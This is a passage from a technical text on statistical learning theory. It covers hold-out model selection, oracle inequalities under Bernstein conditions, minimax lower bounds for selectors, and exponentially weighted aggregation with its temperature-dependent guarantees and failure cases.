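*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023) and most other work state the condition for single predictors, but the candidates here are posteriors. Jensen's inequality extends the condition to them. The excess loss of ρ on an example is the average, over θ drawn from ρ, of the excess loss of θ. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the second moment for ρ is at most the ρ-average of K(R(θ) − R(θ⋆)), which is K(R(ρ) − R(θ⋆)). For β below 1, the same argument works with one more use of Jensen's inequality, which applies because x^β is concave.

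Blanchard and Massart call the proof "disarmingly simple". Let D_j be the loss of ρ_j minus the loss of θ⋆ on one example, and let x_j be its expectation, the excess risk. The chosen candidate has the lowest held-out loss, so its held-out average of D is no larger than the best candidate's. Hence x_chosen − x_best is at most the sampling error in D_chosen − D_best, the amount by which its held-out average falls short of its expectation.

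Bernstein's inequality is a refinement of Hoeffding's that uses the second moment. For one fixed candidate j, with probability at least 1 − e^(−y), the shortfall for D_j − D_best is at most √(2y/m) s_j + y/(3m), where s_j² is the second moment of D_j − D_best. By the triangle inequality and the Bernstein condition, s_j is at most √(Kx_j) + √(Kx_best). A union bound over the candidates sets y = log(M/δ), and the inequality then covers the chosen candidate too:

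x_chosen − x_best ≤ √(2Ky/m) ( √x_chosen + √x_best ) + y/(3m).

To remove the square roots, we use 2√(ab) ≤ a + b for non-negative a and b, which shows that √(2Kyx/m) is at most εx + Ky/(2εm). Applying this bound to both excess risks, moving εx_chosen to the left and dividing by 1 − ε gives the theorem.

With K = 1 and ε = 1/2 in the running example, the added term is 2 × (2 + 1/3) × log(1,000)/2,000, or about 0.016.

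### Adapting to an unknown noise level

The procedure does not depend on K or β. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest held-out loss whether the labels are clean or noisy, and the error is small when the problem is easy. Blanchard and Massart prove their theorem for general noise conditions, and for an exponent β the added term shrinks like log M times m^(−1/(2−β)). They contrast this with adding a complexity penalty to the training loss. They write that it is hard to design a penalty that adapts to the noise, and that the known ones contain constants that are too pessimistic or depend on the unknown distribution.

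The added term is usually smaller than the error the candidates make in learning if each candidate minimises the training loss over some model, the two parts of the sample are of similar size, and M grows no faster than a power of n.

This kind of adaptation helps only in the oracle inequality, because a learner that does not know K cannot report the 0.016 as part of a certificate. The added term also depends a good deal on K at this sample size. If the probability of label 1 always stays at least 0.1 away from 1/2, the margin condition gives K = 5 and the added term rises to 0.071, barely below the 0.074 obtained with no condition.

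Squared loss is a more favourable case. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) lists bounded squared loss and logistic loss among the losses with β = 1. For squared loss with labels and predictions in [0,1], a calculation in Mitchell and van de Geer's *Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection* (2008) gives K = 2 whatever the noise, provided θ⋆ is the true conditional mean of the label. The added term is then 0.030.

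### The multiplier

With ε = 1/2, the added term is small, but the theorem multiplies the best candidate's excess risk by three. If that excess risk is 0.05, the theorem bounds the chosen candidate's excess risk by 0.166. A smaller ε lowers the multiplier and raises the added term. The learner does not have to choose ε, because it appears only in the analysis. The inequality before the last step of the proof is stronger than the theorem for any single ε. Solving it as a quadratic in √x_chosen gives the third column below, again for K = 1.

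| Excess risk of the best candidate | Bound with ε = 1/2 | Bound from the quadratic | Hoeffding, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.20 | 0.616 | 0.282 | 0.274 |

So the usual form of the theorem is useful only if some candidate has a very low excess risk, below about 0.03 in this example. Mitchell and van de Geer prove a bound of the same shape as the quadratic one and conclude that the ratio of the two excess risks tends to 1 when the best candidate's excess risk is much larger than (log M)/m. But a ratio near 1 doesn't imply a small difference. Between the second and last rows of the table, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.4 while the difference grows from 0.025 to 0.082.

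The difference grows because the best candidate's held-out loss is noisy. If its excess risk is x, its loss relative to θ⋆ has a sampling error of order √(Kx/m), which is much larger than 1/m unless x is tiny. The proof bounds this error by a constant multiple of x plus a term of order K/m, so it does not appear separately in the result.

The factor of three would have no effect if θ⋆ were the best candidate, because it would multiply zero. But the Bernstein condition would then have to hold relative to that candidate, and the near-ties described earlier would make K large.

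A multiplier above 1 is usually harmless in proofs about rates of convergence, where constants do not matter, and theorists still routinely use such inequalities as lemmas. For squared loss with unbounded label noise, *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (2026) has one with multiplier 3, and *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) has one with multiplier 2 (ε = 1/3 above).

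### Training on fewer examples

The oracle inequality compares the chosen candidate with the best one trained on 8,000 examples. Every candidate would probably have been a little better if trained on all 10,000. Holding out a fifth of the data raises a candidate's excess risk by about 12% if that risk falls like 1/√n, and by 25% if it falls like 1/n. Blanchard and Massart observe that an even split should lose a factor of up to 2. They add that penalty methods let every candidate train on the whole sample, but that the constants in the theory of penalties are so loose that they outweigh this advantage.

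Many practitioners pick a configuration on the held-out data and then retrain it on everything. This often works well, but the guarantee does not carry over, because no independent data have tested the retrained predictor. (Bounds that use both parts of a split come up later, with priors learned from data.)

### Two constant predictions and a coin

In general, no method of picking a candidate can both remove the multiplier and keep the fast rate. A small example shows why. There are two candidates, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. The loss is squared error, and the label Y is either 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√m) of being 1, or about 0.511 for m = 2,000.

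Predicting 1 has risk 0.489 and predicting 0 has risk 0.511. The expected number of ones in 2,000 flips is 1,022, with a standard deviation of about 22. With probability about 16%, there are fewer than 1,000 ones and the learner picks the wrong candidate, which raises its risk by 1/√m, or 0.022. Its expected excess risk over the better candidate is therefore about 0.16/√m. The coin could equally have the opposite bias, and no rule has an error probability below 16% under both biases. So every rule has expected excess risk of order 1/√m under at least one of the two biases.

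Yet a learner that always predicts 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1/4 on every example. Without using the data, it achieves a loss more than 0.23 lower than that of either candidate.

This is consistent with Blanchard and Massart's theorem. The best possible prediction is 0.511, and the better candidate's excess risk relative to it is 0.239. The theorem's bound allows three times that excess risk, so a mistake of 0.022 falls well within it. If excess risk is instead measured relative to the better candidate, the Bernstein condition needs K of about 45, because the two losses differ by 1 on every example, which makes the second moment of their difference 1, while the risks differ by only 0.022.

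*Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm* (2010) shows that picking the predictor with the lowest empirical risk under squared loss can give a rate as slow as 1/√n for other small classes as well, depending on the geometry of the class and the target. It also describes that rate as very pessimistic in many cases.

### The lower bound for any selector

With more candidates the loss grows by a factor of √(log M). Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, proved that for every rule that outputs one of M candidates, there is a problem with squared loss on which its expected excess risk over the best candidate is at least

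c σ √( (log M)/m ),

where c > 0 is an absolute constant and σ is the noise level.

In this construction, each example is a vector Z of M independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. Coordinate k has mean (σ/2)√((log M)/m), and the others have mean zero. Candidate j is the vector e_j, with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A vector θ has loss ½θ·θ − Z·θ, which is half the squared distance between θ and Z, minus ½Z·Z, a term that does not depend on θ. Candidate k has risk ½ − (σ/2)√((log M)/m) and the others have risk ½, so choosing the best candidate requires finding the coordinate with the positive mean.

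With 50 candidates, the best one has a head start of about 0.99σ/√m. Each candidate's held-out average has noise of σ/√m, and the luckiest of the other 49 gains about 2.2σ/√m from it. To cover every possible rule, Juditsky and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the distributions of the whole sample for two different values of k. It comes to (log M)/4, and a standard result on testing many hypotheses then implies that any rule misses k with at least some constant probability. (Their proof drops a factor of ½ from the gap between the risks, which affects only c.)

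Picking the lowest held-out loss achieves this rate, so no selector can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. To do better, the learner has to use a predictor outside the set of candidates. In this construction, the plain average of 50 candidates has a risk of about 0.01, while each candidate's risk is about 0.5. Juditsky and colleagues prove that averaging with exponential weights, covered in the next section, has an error of order (log M)/m here.

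Picking by empirical risk can be suboptimal in classification as well as in the construction with Gaussian losses and orthogonal candidates. In *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, Lecué considered M binary classifiers and a range of loss functions. When the loss is somewhat more than convex, picking by empirical risk is suboptimal, with or without a penalty and even under the margin condition, while exponential weights achieve the optimal rate. Mitchell and van de Geer conjecture that picking by empirical risk cannot give a sharp inequality in a general setting.

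### One noise condition for all candidates

The theorem adapts to an unknown K, but the same K must hold for all the candidates. If the best candidate is in an easy situation, a stronger theorem might bound the learner's extra loss using only that candidate's noise, rather than the noise of the worst of the 50.

Arlot and Bartlett (2011), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, call this strong margin adaptivity and show that it is impossible in general. They construct two fixed classifiers such that, for every n and every selection rule, there is a distribution under which the rule's excess risk exceeds the hoped-for bound by a factor of order √n/log n, with at least a constant probability. For one of the two classifiers, the excess risk and the term that accounts for its own noise are both of order 1/n, yet the learner cannot guarantee anything better than order 1/√n,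 even by randomising the choice between the classifiers.

The coin example shows the mechanism when the loss is classification error. If ones are slightly more common, always predicting 1 is the best possible classifier, so its excess risk is zero and it needs no allowance for noise. Always predicting 0 has a tiny excess risk but disagrees with the best classifier on every example, which is enough to raise K to √m. The added term K/m is then 1/√m, the same as the excess risk in the coin example. The learner's guarantee must allow for the bad candidate's noise because the learner cannot tell the two classifiers apart. Averaging their predictions no longer helps, since no prediction between 0 and 1 is useful under classification error.

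Arlot and Bartlett give several situations in which the difficulty goes away. In one, all the models share a noise condition, as in Blanchard and Massart's theorem. In another, the models are nested, each containing the one before, and they prove strong adaptivity for penalties that the learner can compute from the data. PAC-Bayes candidates trained with different priors and temperatures are rarely nested. The negative result also relies on a distribution that changes with n. For two fixed classifiers and a fixed distribution, the lowest empirical risk identifies the better one once n is large enough, but 2,000 examples may be far too few.

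### Averaging over several splits

The configuration that hold-out picks also depends on which 2,000 examples the learner happened to set aside. Blanchard and Massart note that the method is quite unstable in practice, which is why people prefer cross-validation. Cross-validation repeats the split V times, averages each candidate's held-out losses over the splits, picks one configuration and retrains it on all the data.

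Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle (2019), in *Aggregated Hold-Out*, study a method that reverses the order. On each split the learner trains all the configurations and picks the one with the lowest held-out loss. It then averages the V chosen predictors, or lets them vote if the task is classification. Practitioners already did this, partly through a popular software library, but Maillard and colleagues gave the first guarantees. If the risk is convex, the average has risk no higher than the mean risk of the V predictors, so in expectation it is at least as good as a single hold-out, and every oracle inequality for hold-out carries over. A majority vote costs a further constant factor. Under the margin condition their inequality for the vote has multiplier 3, and their method of proof cannot bring it down to 2 or below. (They print the training size in the added term, though the hold-out argument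 points to the held-out size.)

In their experiments, aggregated hold-out does much better than these bounds suggest. One task was regression on 500 examples using a support vector method, with 18 regularisation strengths to choose from. Results were averaged over 1,000 simulated samples. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of splits from one to five. With at least half the data used for training and at least five splits, aggregated hold-out clearly beat cross-validation run with the same settings. At its best it also beat the oracle, which trains every configuration on all 500 examples and keeps the one with the lowest true risk, something no method that picks a single configuration can do.

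On a classification task with nearest-neighbour rules, the vote did better than cross-validation with ten or more splits and worse with two. Both had at least four times the oracle's excess risk of 0.0034. Maillard and colleagues recommend ten or more splits, with 80% of the data used for training, as in the running example. They leave proving that the method can improve on cross-validation as an open problem.

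For PAC-Bayes candidates, the benefit of using several splits depends on how the learner combines the V chosen posteriors. If it draws one of them at random and then draws a predictor from it, the Gibbs risk equals the mean of the V Gibbs risks. This reduces the variation caused by the random split but does not lower the expected risk. To gain more, the learner has to average predictions or take a vote. With ten splits, the certificates remain valid if δ is divided among the splits as well as the 50 candidates, which raises the margin only from 0.042 to 0.048. The amount of training increases more, because the learner must build 500 posteriors instead of 50.

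### Choosing classifiers that face an attacker

The proof of the hold-out theorem assumes very little about the loss, and a recent result makes use of this. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who can move each input by up to a distance r before the classifier receives it. A classifier's adversarial risk is the probability that at least one such move causes it to misclassify the input. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest adversarial error on held-out data.

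Zhang and colleagues measure excess risk against the best possible classifier with no attacker. Suppose that the probability of label 1 lies within t of 1/2 for a fraction of inputs of at most order t^α. They show that the excess adversarial loss then has variance of at most order (excess risk)^(α/(1+α)), which is a Bernstein condition with β = α/(1+α). The rest of the argument goes through as before. The expected excess risk of the chosen classifier is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term of order

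( log(2M)/m )^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The multiplier matters more here than in ordinary classification. With a fixed r, even the best classifier usually has positive excess risk on this scale, because the attacker does some damage however much data the learner has. Under the theorem, the chosen classifier may have twice that excess risk. Zhang and colleagues are interested in rates of convergence, which ignore constant factors.

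They use the inequality to choose how much to smooth the data in each direction, holding out only about n/log n of the n examples (1,086 out of 10,000). With two input features, there are then at most 120 candidates to compare. In most of the cases they consider, the selection error is of smaller order than the learning error, and the learner attains the best possible rate without knowing how smooth the problem is. An earlier method for the corresponding regression problem missed the best rate by a logarithmic factor.

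One of their simulations varied only the held-out loss. With 400 examples, they selected the amount of smoothing once by adversarial error and once by ordinary error. Selecting by adversarial error gave lower adversarial risk, especially at larger r, and raised ordinary risk only modestly.

They also combined 11 splits by majority vote, following Maillard and colleagues, and tested the result on 569 breast cancer cases with three features. The average test error over 17 attack strengths was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two methods that train neural networks against attacks and 8.9% and 9.6% for two nearest-neighbour methods. The comparison is between complete methods, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the selection rule.

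## Averaging the candidates with exponential weights

The lower bound for selectors does not apply to a learner that may average its candidates. Such a learner first turns each posterior into one ordinary predictor, its mean prediction

f_j(x) = average over θ drawn from ρ_j of θ(x),

and fixes it before opening the held-out data. For neural networks, the 100 networks drawn in advance can again stand in for ρ_j. The learner then computes the held-out loss r(f_j) of each mean prediction on the m = 2,000 examples and outputs

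f̂(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + … + w_50 f_50(x), with w_j proportional to exp( −m r(f_j)/T ).

This predictor is the exponentially weighted aggregate. In the notation of Catoni's bound, λ = m/T. At T = 4, λ is 500, so a candidate with a held-out loss of 0.10 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.11.

This section uses squared loss, with labels and predictions in [0,1] unless stated otherwise. If the labels are 0 and 1, the predictions are probabilities and the loss is the Brier score. Since R(f_j) is at most the Gibbs risk R(ρ_j), the guarantees below also hold relative to the best Gibbs risk.

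Rigollet and Tsybakov (2012) point out in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* that these weights, which minimise Catoni's bound, do not minimise the held-out loss of the average prediction. The bound still gives the learner a certificate, with a margin of at most 0.045 at T = 4, compared with 0.042 for picking one candidate. The advantage of averaging appears in the oracle inequality.

### What averaging gains

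A loss is strongly convex with constant μ if it remains convex in the prediction after we subtract μ/2 times the squared prediction. For any weights on the candidates, it then satisfies

loss of the average prediction ≤ average loss − (μ/2) × variance of the predictions.

For squared loss, μ = 2 and the two sides are equal. The variance is large when the candidates disagree, which is also when their held-out losses are hardest to compare.

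A rough calculation with two candidates shows how the two effects balance. Let x be the difference between their risks and d² the expected squared difference between their predictions. On any example, their losses differ by at most twice the difference between their predictions, so the comparison on held-out data has a sampling error of at most 2d/√m. If x is well above this, the learner can usually tell from the data which candidate is better. If x is smaller, the learner can give each candidate half the weight. The average has excess risk x/2 − d²/4 over the better candidate, which is at most d/√m − d²/4. This bound is at most 1/m for any d.

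Getting the weights to behave this way automatically is difficult when there are many candidates and x and d are unknown. Whether they do depends on the temperature.

### The progressive mixture rule

Catoni obtained the first sharp inequalities with an error of order (log M)/m in 1999, as Rigollet and Tsybakov recount. He used the progressive mixture rule, which builds m + 1 aggregates h_0, …, h_m and outputs their plain average. The weights of h_i depend only on the first i held-out examples, so h_0 is the unweighted mean of the candidates and h_m is the aggregate f̂. In *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, Audibert traces the idea of averaging over sample sizes to Barron's work on density estimation.

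Audibert's version of the theorem requires exp(−loss/T) to be a concave function of the prediction. For squared loss with labels and predictions in [0,b], this holds if T is at least 2b². The expected excess risk over the best candidate is then at most T log M/(m+1), or about 0.004 in the running example with T = 2.

To prove it, suppose the learner predicts the held-out labels one at a time, using h_i for example i + 1. Let W_i be the average over the candidates of exp(−total loss on the first i examples/T). Concavity implies that the loss of h_i on the next example is at most −T log(W_{i+1}/W_i). When we add these bounds for i = 0 to m, the intermediate terms cancel and leave −T log W_{m+1}, which is at most the best candidate's total loss plus T log M. The learner has only m examples, so the last one in the sum is an imagined new draw from the same distribution. Since h_i does not depend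 on example i + 1, its expected loss there equals its expected risk. Dividing by m + 1 bounds the average risk of the aggregates, and by convexity the risk of their average is no higher.

Juditsky and colleagues extended the method to other losses, and their result for the Gaussian vectors in the previous section also concerns this rule. Oddly, the rule's output depends on the order of the examples and includes aggregates that have used hardly any data. Suppose 49 candidates each lose 0.05 more than the best one on every example. At T = 2, the first 156 of the 2,001 aggregates put more than half their weight on those 49, whereas h_m gives them almost none. The proof does not justify the seemingly natural choice of using h_m alone, because it bounds only the sum of the risks and so does not rule out that h_m is one of the worst aggregates.

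### Fixed inputs

In fixed-design regression, the inputs (the design) x_1, …, x_m are given, each label is Y_i = f(x_i) + noise, and the aggregate's error is its mean squared distance from the true function f at these inputs. In 2006, Gilbert Leung and Andrew Barron proved a sharp guarantee for the plain aggregate in this setting, for Gaussian noise and candidates such as least-squares fits. The candidates could be fitted to the same labels used to compute the weights. *Sharp oracle inequalities for aggregation of affine estimators* (2011) notes that Edward George had obtained a case of this result in 1986.

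Dalalyan and Tsybakov (2008), in *Aggregation by Exponential Weighting, Sharp PAC-Bayesian Bounds and Sparsity*, treated arbitrary frozen candidates. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and any T of at least 4σ², they proved that the aggregate's expected error is at most the smallest value, over all distributions p on the candidates, of

p-average of the candidates' errors + T KL(p‖π)/m.

With a uniform prior π and all of p on the best candidate, the second term is T log M/m.

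The proof starts with the gap between the aggregate's loss on the observed labels and its true error, which exists because the aggregate's prediction at x_i depends on the noise in Y_i. By Stein's identity, the expected error equals the expected loss on the labels, minus σ², plus a correction of 2σ² times the average rate at which the prediction at x_i changes with Y_i. For exponential weights, that rate is 2/T times the variance of the candidates' predictions at x_i under the weights, so the correction is 4σ²/T times the average variance. Averaging the predictions also makes the loss on the labels lower than the weighted average of the candidates' losses, by exactly the average variance. If T is at least 4σ², this reduction is at least as large as the correction. The aggregate's expected error is then at most the expected weighted average of the candidates' losses, minus σ², and the Donsker-Varadhan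 formula completes the proof.

With σ = 0.1, the temperature can be as low as 0.04, and the error term for 50 candidates is about 0.00008. Rigollet and Tsybakov prove that the lower bound for rules that pick one candidate also holds here. That bound is about 0.004, ignoring constant factors.

Setting these temperatures requires knowledge of the noise. The threshold is different for other noise distributions. For example, T must be at least 2a² for noise spread evenly over [−a,a]. Noise that takes only the values 1 and −1 does not satisfy the assumption behind this argument, although Dalalyan and Tsybakov also give two other methods of proof for wider classes of noise. The theorem covers only the 2,000 inputs that the learner in the running example already has, which is a more serious limitation because the learner will face new inputs.

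### Failure at low temperature

Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, showed that for random inputs the plain aggregate can be suboptimal even on average. There is a constant c₁ such that, for every T up to c₁ and every large odd m, some problem with two candidates gives the aggregate an expected excess risk of order at least 1/√m, while the best possible order for two candidates is 1/m.

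Their construction is equivalent to the coin example in the previous section, with a slightly larger bias. Let c/√m be the difference in risk between the two constant predictions, so that c = 1 in the earlier example. If the better candidate has weight w, the aggregate's excess risk is

(1 − w) c/√m − w(1 − w).

The second term is the gain from averaging, which is substantial only when both candidates have substantial weight. This requires their total held-out losses to differ by at most a few multiples of T, which happens with probability of order T/√m. At a low temperature, one candidate nearly always gets almost all the weight, and with constant probability it is the wrong one.

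Under a normal approximation, with c = 1 and T not too far below 1, the expected excess risk is about (0.159 − 0.242T)/√m, which is positive when T is below about 0.66. For c = 2, the bias that Lecué and Mendelson used, this threshold is about 0.84. It rises towards 1 as c grows but never exceeds it. At T = 4, the aggregate's risk in the coin example is on average about 0.018 lower than the better candidate's.

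The Bernstein condition excludes such examples. Under that condition with β = 1, Lecué and Mendelson proved that the aggregate has a fast rate even at low temperatures, because it behaves much like the candidate with the lowest held-out loss, which also has a fast rate. Together with earlier results for higher temperatures, their result gives an error of order (T+1) log M/m at every temperature, with constants that depend on K.

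Lecué and Mendelson left open whether a large enough constant temperature would suffice without the condition. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested that the contrast with fixed designs arises either because the two settings differ more than they seem to, or because the aggregate changes abruptly from failure to success at some constant temperature. They conjectured the second, but advised against using exponential weights in practice with random inputs, partly because the result depends so much on T.

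### The 2026 theorem

Høgsgaard and colleagues proved the conjecture in July 2026. For squared loss with labels and predictions in [0,b], and any T of at least 4b²,

expected risk of f̂ ≤ risk of the best candidate + T log M/(m+1).

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any fixed candidate functions, and it does not require a Bernstein condition. With 50 candidates, 2,000 held-out examples and T = 4, the error term is about 0.008, compared with a bound of 0.031 for drawing a candidate at random. The progressive mixture rule has a still smaller bound, 0.004, because its theorem allows T = 2.

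Unlike the fixed-design result, the theorem requires the learner to know only the range of the labels and nothing about the noise. The next section covers samples on which the aggregate does much worse than this average.

The proof has three steps.

1. *Leaving one example out.* Add the new test example to the held-out ones, which makes N = m + 1 examples. Remove one of them, compute the weights from the other m, and record the aggregate's loss on the removed example. All N examples come from the same distribution, so the expected loss is the same whichever one we remove, and it equals the expected risk of f̂. The expected risk is therefore the expectation of the average of these N losses. It is enough to show that, for every fixed set of N examples, this average is at most the best candidate's average loss plus T log M/N. Taking expectations then gives the theorem, because the expected loss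 of whichever candidate is best on the sample is at most the lowest risk.

2. *Tilting.* Let p_j be the weights computed from all N examples. Removing example i multiplies the weight of candidate j by exp(its loss on example i/T), before rescaling. The new weights q_j therefore favour the candidates that do badly on exactly the example that the aggregate must now predict. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that averaging makes up for this:

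   loss of the q-average prediction ≤ p-average of the candidates' losses.

3. *Entropy.* Sum the tilting inequality over the N examples. On the right is the p-average of the candidates' total losses. The weights p minimise this average minus T times their entropy. Putting all the weight on the best candidate gives its total loss and zero entropy, and no distribution over M candidates has entropy above log M. The p-average is therefore at most the best total loss plus T log M, and dividing by N completes the proof.

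The second step is the new one. For squared loss, let V be the size of a candidate's error on the removed example, and let r be the square root of the p-average of V². The function exp(v²/T)/(v + r) does not increase for v between 0 and b, because its derivative has the sign of 2v(v+r)/T − 1, and 2v(v+r) is at most 4b². This is where the condition on T comes from. Comparing the values of the function at v and r gives

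(v − r) exp(v²/T) ≤ (v² − r²) × exp(r²/T)/(2r).

If r is zero, every candidate with positive weight predicts the label exactly and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we replace v with V and take the p-average. The right side becomes zero because r² is the p-average of V², so the q-average of V is at most r. The absolute error of the q-average prediction is no larger than the q-average of the absolute errors, so its square is at most r², which is the p-average loss.

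The theorem also holds for other losses that are bounded by B, strongly convex with constant μ and Lipschitz in the prediction with constant L, if (L²/T) exp(B/T) ≤ μ/2. The argument resembles the one for fixed designs. Tilting moves the average prediction by at most (L/T) exp(B/T) times the variance of the predictions, which raises the loss by at most L times that amount. Strong convexity offsets this increase with a gain of μ/2 times the variance. For squared loss, this argument requires T to be at least about 4.9b², slightly more than the direct proof requires.

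Høgsgaard and colleagues say that the idea of the proof, particularly the tilting inequality for squared loss, came from their interactions with ChatGPT 5.5, an OpenAI language model.

### Why Jensen's inequality is too weak

By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the q-average prediction is at most the q-average of the losses. Proving the tilting step this way discards the gain from averaging and leaves the expected loss of a candidate drawn at random from the tilted weights.

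Suppose two candidates have equal weight and make errors of 0 and 1 on the removed example. At T = 4, tilting changes the weights to 0.44 and 0.56. The average prediction then has an error of 0.56 and a squared loss of 0.32, below the p-average loss of 0.5. Jensen's inequality bounds this squared loss only by 0.56, which is above 0.5.

In general, the q-average loss can exceed the p-average by a factor of up to exp(B/T), or 1.28 for T = 4 and losses in [0,1]. This factor would multiply the best candidate's risk in the theorem. If that risk is 0.10, the factor alone adds 0.028, more than three times the whole error term of the sharp theorem. Raising the temperature T brings the factor closer to 1 but increases T log M/(m+1). The best T gives a total error of about 0.031, which shrinks only like 1/√m as m grows.

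A related result shows how much depends on averaging the predictions. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, study the same leave-one-out problem for rules that must output one candidate's prediction at each input. Such a rule may switch candidates from one input to the next, and the loss can be any continuous, nondecreasing function of the absolute error that starts at zero and has a maximum of B. If the best candidate's average loss is at most r, the smallest excess loss that a rule can guarantee for every set of M candidates is of order

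√( B r log M/N ) + B log M/N,

or B if that is smaller. Choosing at random does not improve this order. With r = 0.10 and 50 candidates, the first term is about 0.014 and the second 0.002, before constants. The constant in their upper bound is 32,768, so the result concerns rates and gives no useful number at this sample size. But it does show that the square-root term is the price of not averaging, and that it disappears only when some candidate has almost no loss.

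### Why the temperature must not grow with the sample

A high temperature protects against putting all the weight on the wrong candidate, but it also leaves weight on candidates that are clearly worse. Høgsgaard and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a simple problem in which every label is 0. One candidate always predicts 0, and the other M − 1 always predict the same small number a. There is no noise, and a single example is enough to identify the best candidate.

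The worse candidates each have a loss of a², so together they have (M−1) exp(−ma²/T) times the weight of the best one. If a² = T log(M−1)/m, this ratio is 1. The aggregate then always predicts a/2, and its excess risk is T log(M−1)/(4m), provided a is at most 1. A somewhat smaller a gives a larger excess risk. With 50 candidates, m = 2,000 and T = 4, the excess risk is largest at a ≈ 0.071, where the 49 worse candidates keep about 80% of the weight. The excess risk there is 0.0032, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.0078.

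This excess risk occurs on every sample and grows in proportion to T. At T = √m, about 45, the same construction gives an excess risk of 0.036, while picking the candidate with the lowest held-out loss would give zero. So if T grows with m, the error shrinks more slowly than (log M)/m. If T grows without regard to M, the excess risk on some problems with about exp(m/T) candidates tends to 1, its largest possible value, although (log M)/m tends to zero.

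As M increases, the worst case of this construction approaches T log M/m. So at every fixed temperature of 4 or more, the theorem's error term, including its constant, is the best possible for large M and m.

Fifty training runs may well include many near-copies of one predictor, and a uniform prior counts each copy separately. The proof also works for a non-uniform prior p, with weights proportional to p(j) exp(−m r(f_j)/T). The error term for candidate j is then T log(1/p(j))/(m+1). In the example, giving half the prior weight to the single candidate and half to the 49 copies together reduces the bound from 0.0078 to 0.0014. The learner is allowed to use the 8,000 training examples to find the copies.

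### The temperature ranges

The table shows the worst case for squared loss on [0,1]. For labels and predictions in [0,b], all the temperatures scale with b².

| Temperature | Expected excess risk of the aggregate |
|---|---|
| Constant, up to c₁ | At least of order 1/√m, even with two candidates |
| Constant, between c₁ and 4 | Optimal order not settled |
| Constant, 4 or more | At most T log M/(m+1) |
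| Growing with m | Larger than order (log M)/m |

Lecué and Mendelson did not compute c₁. By the normal approximation above, the aggregate fails on coin examples at any constant temperature below about 1 but not at higher ones, so the unsettled range is roughly 1 to 4.

The existing proof does not work for temperatures T below 4, because the tilting inequality is false there. Suppose the label is 0, nearly all the weight is on candidates that predict 1, and a little is on one that predicts slightly less than 1. For any T below 4, some choice of the weights and that last prediction gives the tilted average a larger loss than the inequality allows. The aggregate might still achieve the optimal rate at such temperatures, since the theorem only requires the inequality to hold on average over the N examples, but a proof would have to show that gains on some examples offset the losses on others.

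## Combining candidates with a high-probability guarantee

The fast rate for exponential weights at T = 4 holds only on average over samples. A stronger guarantee would be that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk over the best candidate ≤ C log(M/δ)/m

for some constant C. Exponential weights do not satisfy this at any temperature, but the star algorithm and Q-aggregation do. The setting is still squared loss, with labels and predictions in [0,1] and mean predictions f_1 to f_50 fixed in advance.

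### Good samples and bad samples

The coin example shows how a procedure can do well on average and badly on many samples. One candidate always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and a label is 1 with probability 0.511. Let S be the number of ones minus the number of zeros among the 2,000 labels. At T = 4 the better candidate, which predicts 1, gets weight w = 1/(1 + exp(−S/4)). The aggregate's excess risk is (1 − w)(1/√m − w), which is positive only if w is below 1/√m, or 0.022. This happens when S is −16 or lower, on about 9% of samples, and on most of these the excess risk is above 0.019. On another 10% of samples, S lies between −8 and 8, so the weights are fairly even and the aggregate beats the better candidate by between 0.085 and 0.24. These gains are large enough to bring the mean excess risk down to the −0.018 found earlier.

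The mean excess risk can therefore be small even when the excess risk is large on many samples. Audibert shows, however, that a high-probability bound with a log(1/δ) term implies a bound in expectation if it holds for every δ. Integrating the bound above over δ gives a mean excess risk of at most C(log M + 1)/m.

### Every temperature fails

Lecué and Mendelson proved that exponential weights have this weakness at all temperatures up to order √m/log m. They use the coin with twice the bias. With at least some constant probability, the worse candidate ends up ahead by √m or more in total held-out loss, which leaves the better one a weight of at most exp(−√m/T). The limit on T keeps this weight well below 1/√m, so the gain from averaging is too small to make up for the mistake, and the excess risk is at least 1/(2√m). Their proof gives a lower bound of only about 1 in 60,000 on the probability,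 but they needed only some positive constant and didn't try to make it large.

More candidates can make failure almost certain. For a low enough constant temperature, Lecué and Mendelson construct a problem with about √(m log m) candidates where, with probability tending to 1 as m grows, one bad candidate receives nearly all the weight and the excess risk is of order √((log M)/m).

Raising the temperature further does not help, as Høgsgaard and colleagues showed for all T above order √m/log m. They reuse the problem in which every label is 0, one candidate predicts 0 and the others predict the same small number a, now with a² = 1/√m. About exp(√m/T) copies of the worse candidate are enough to hold at least half the weight, which makes the excess risk at least 1/(4√m) on every sample. With m = 2,000 and T = √m, four candidates are enough. The three worse ones predict 0.15, hold 52% of the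 weight and cause an excess risk of 0.006. Near the lower end of the temperature range, the construction may need many more candidates, but their number M grows at most like a power of m, so (log M)/m is still far smaller than 1/√m.

The progressive mixture rule, which averages the aggregates computed on the first 0, 1, …, m examples, has a similar problem. Audibert, in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* (2007), proved that with probability at least 1 − δ its excess risk is at most

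√( 2 log(2/δ)/(m+1) ) + T log M/(m+1).

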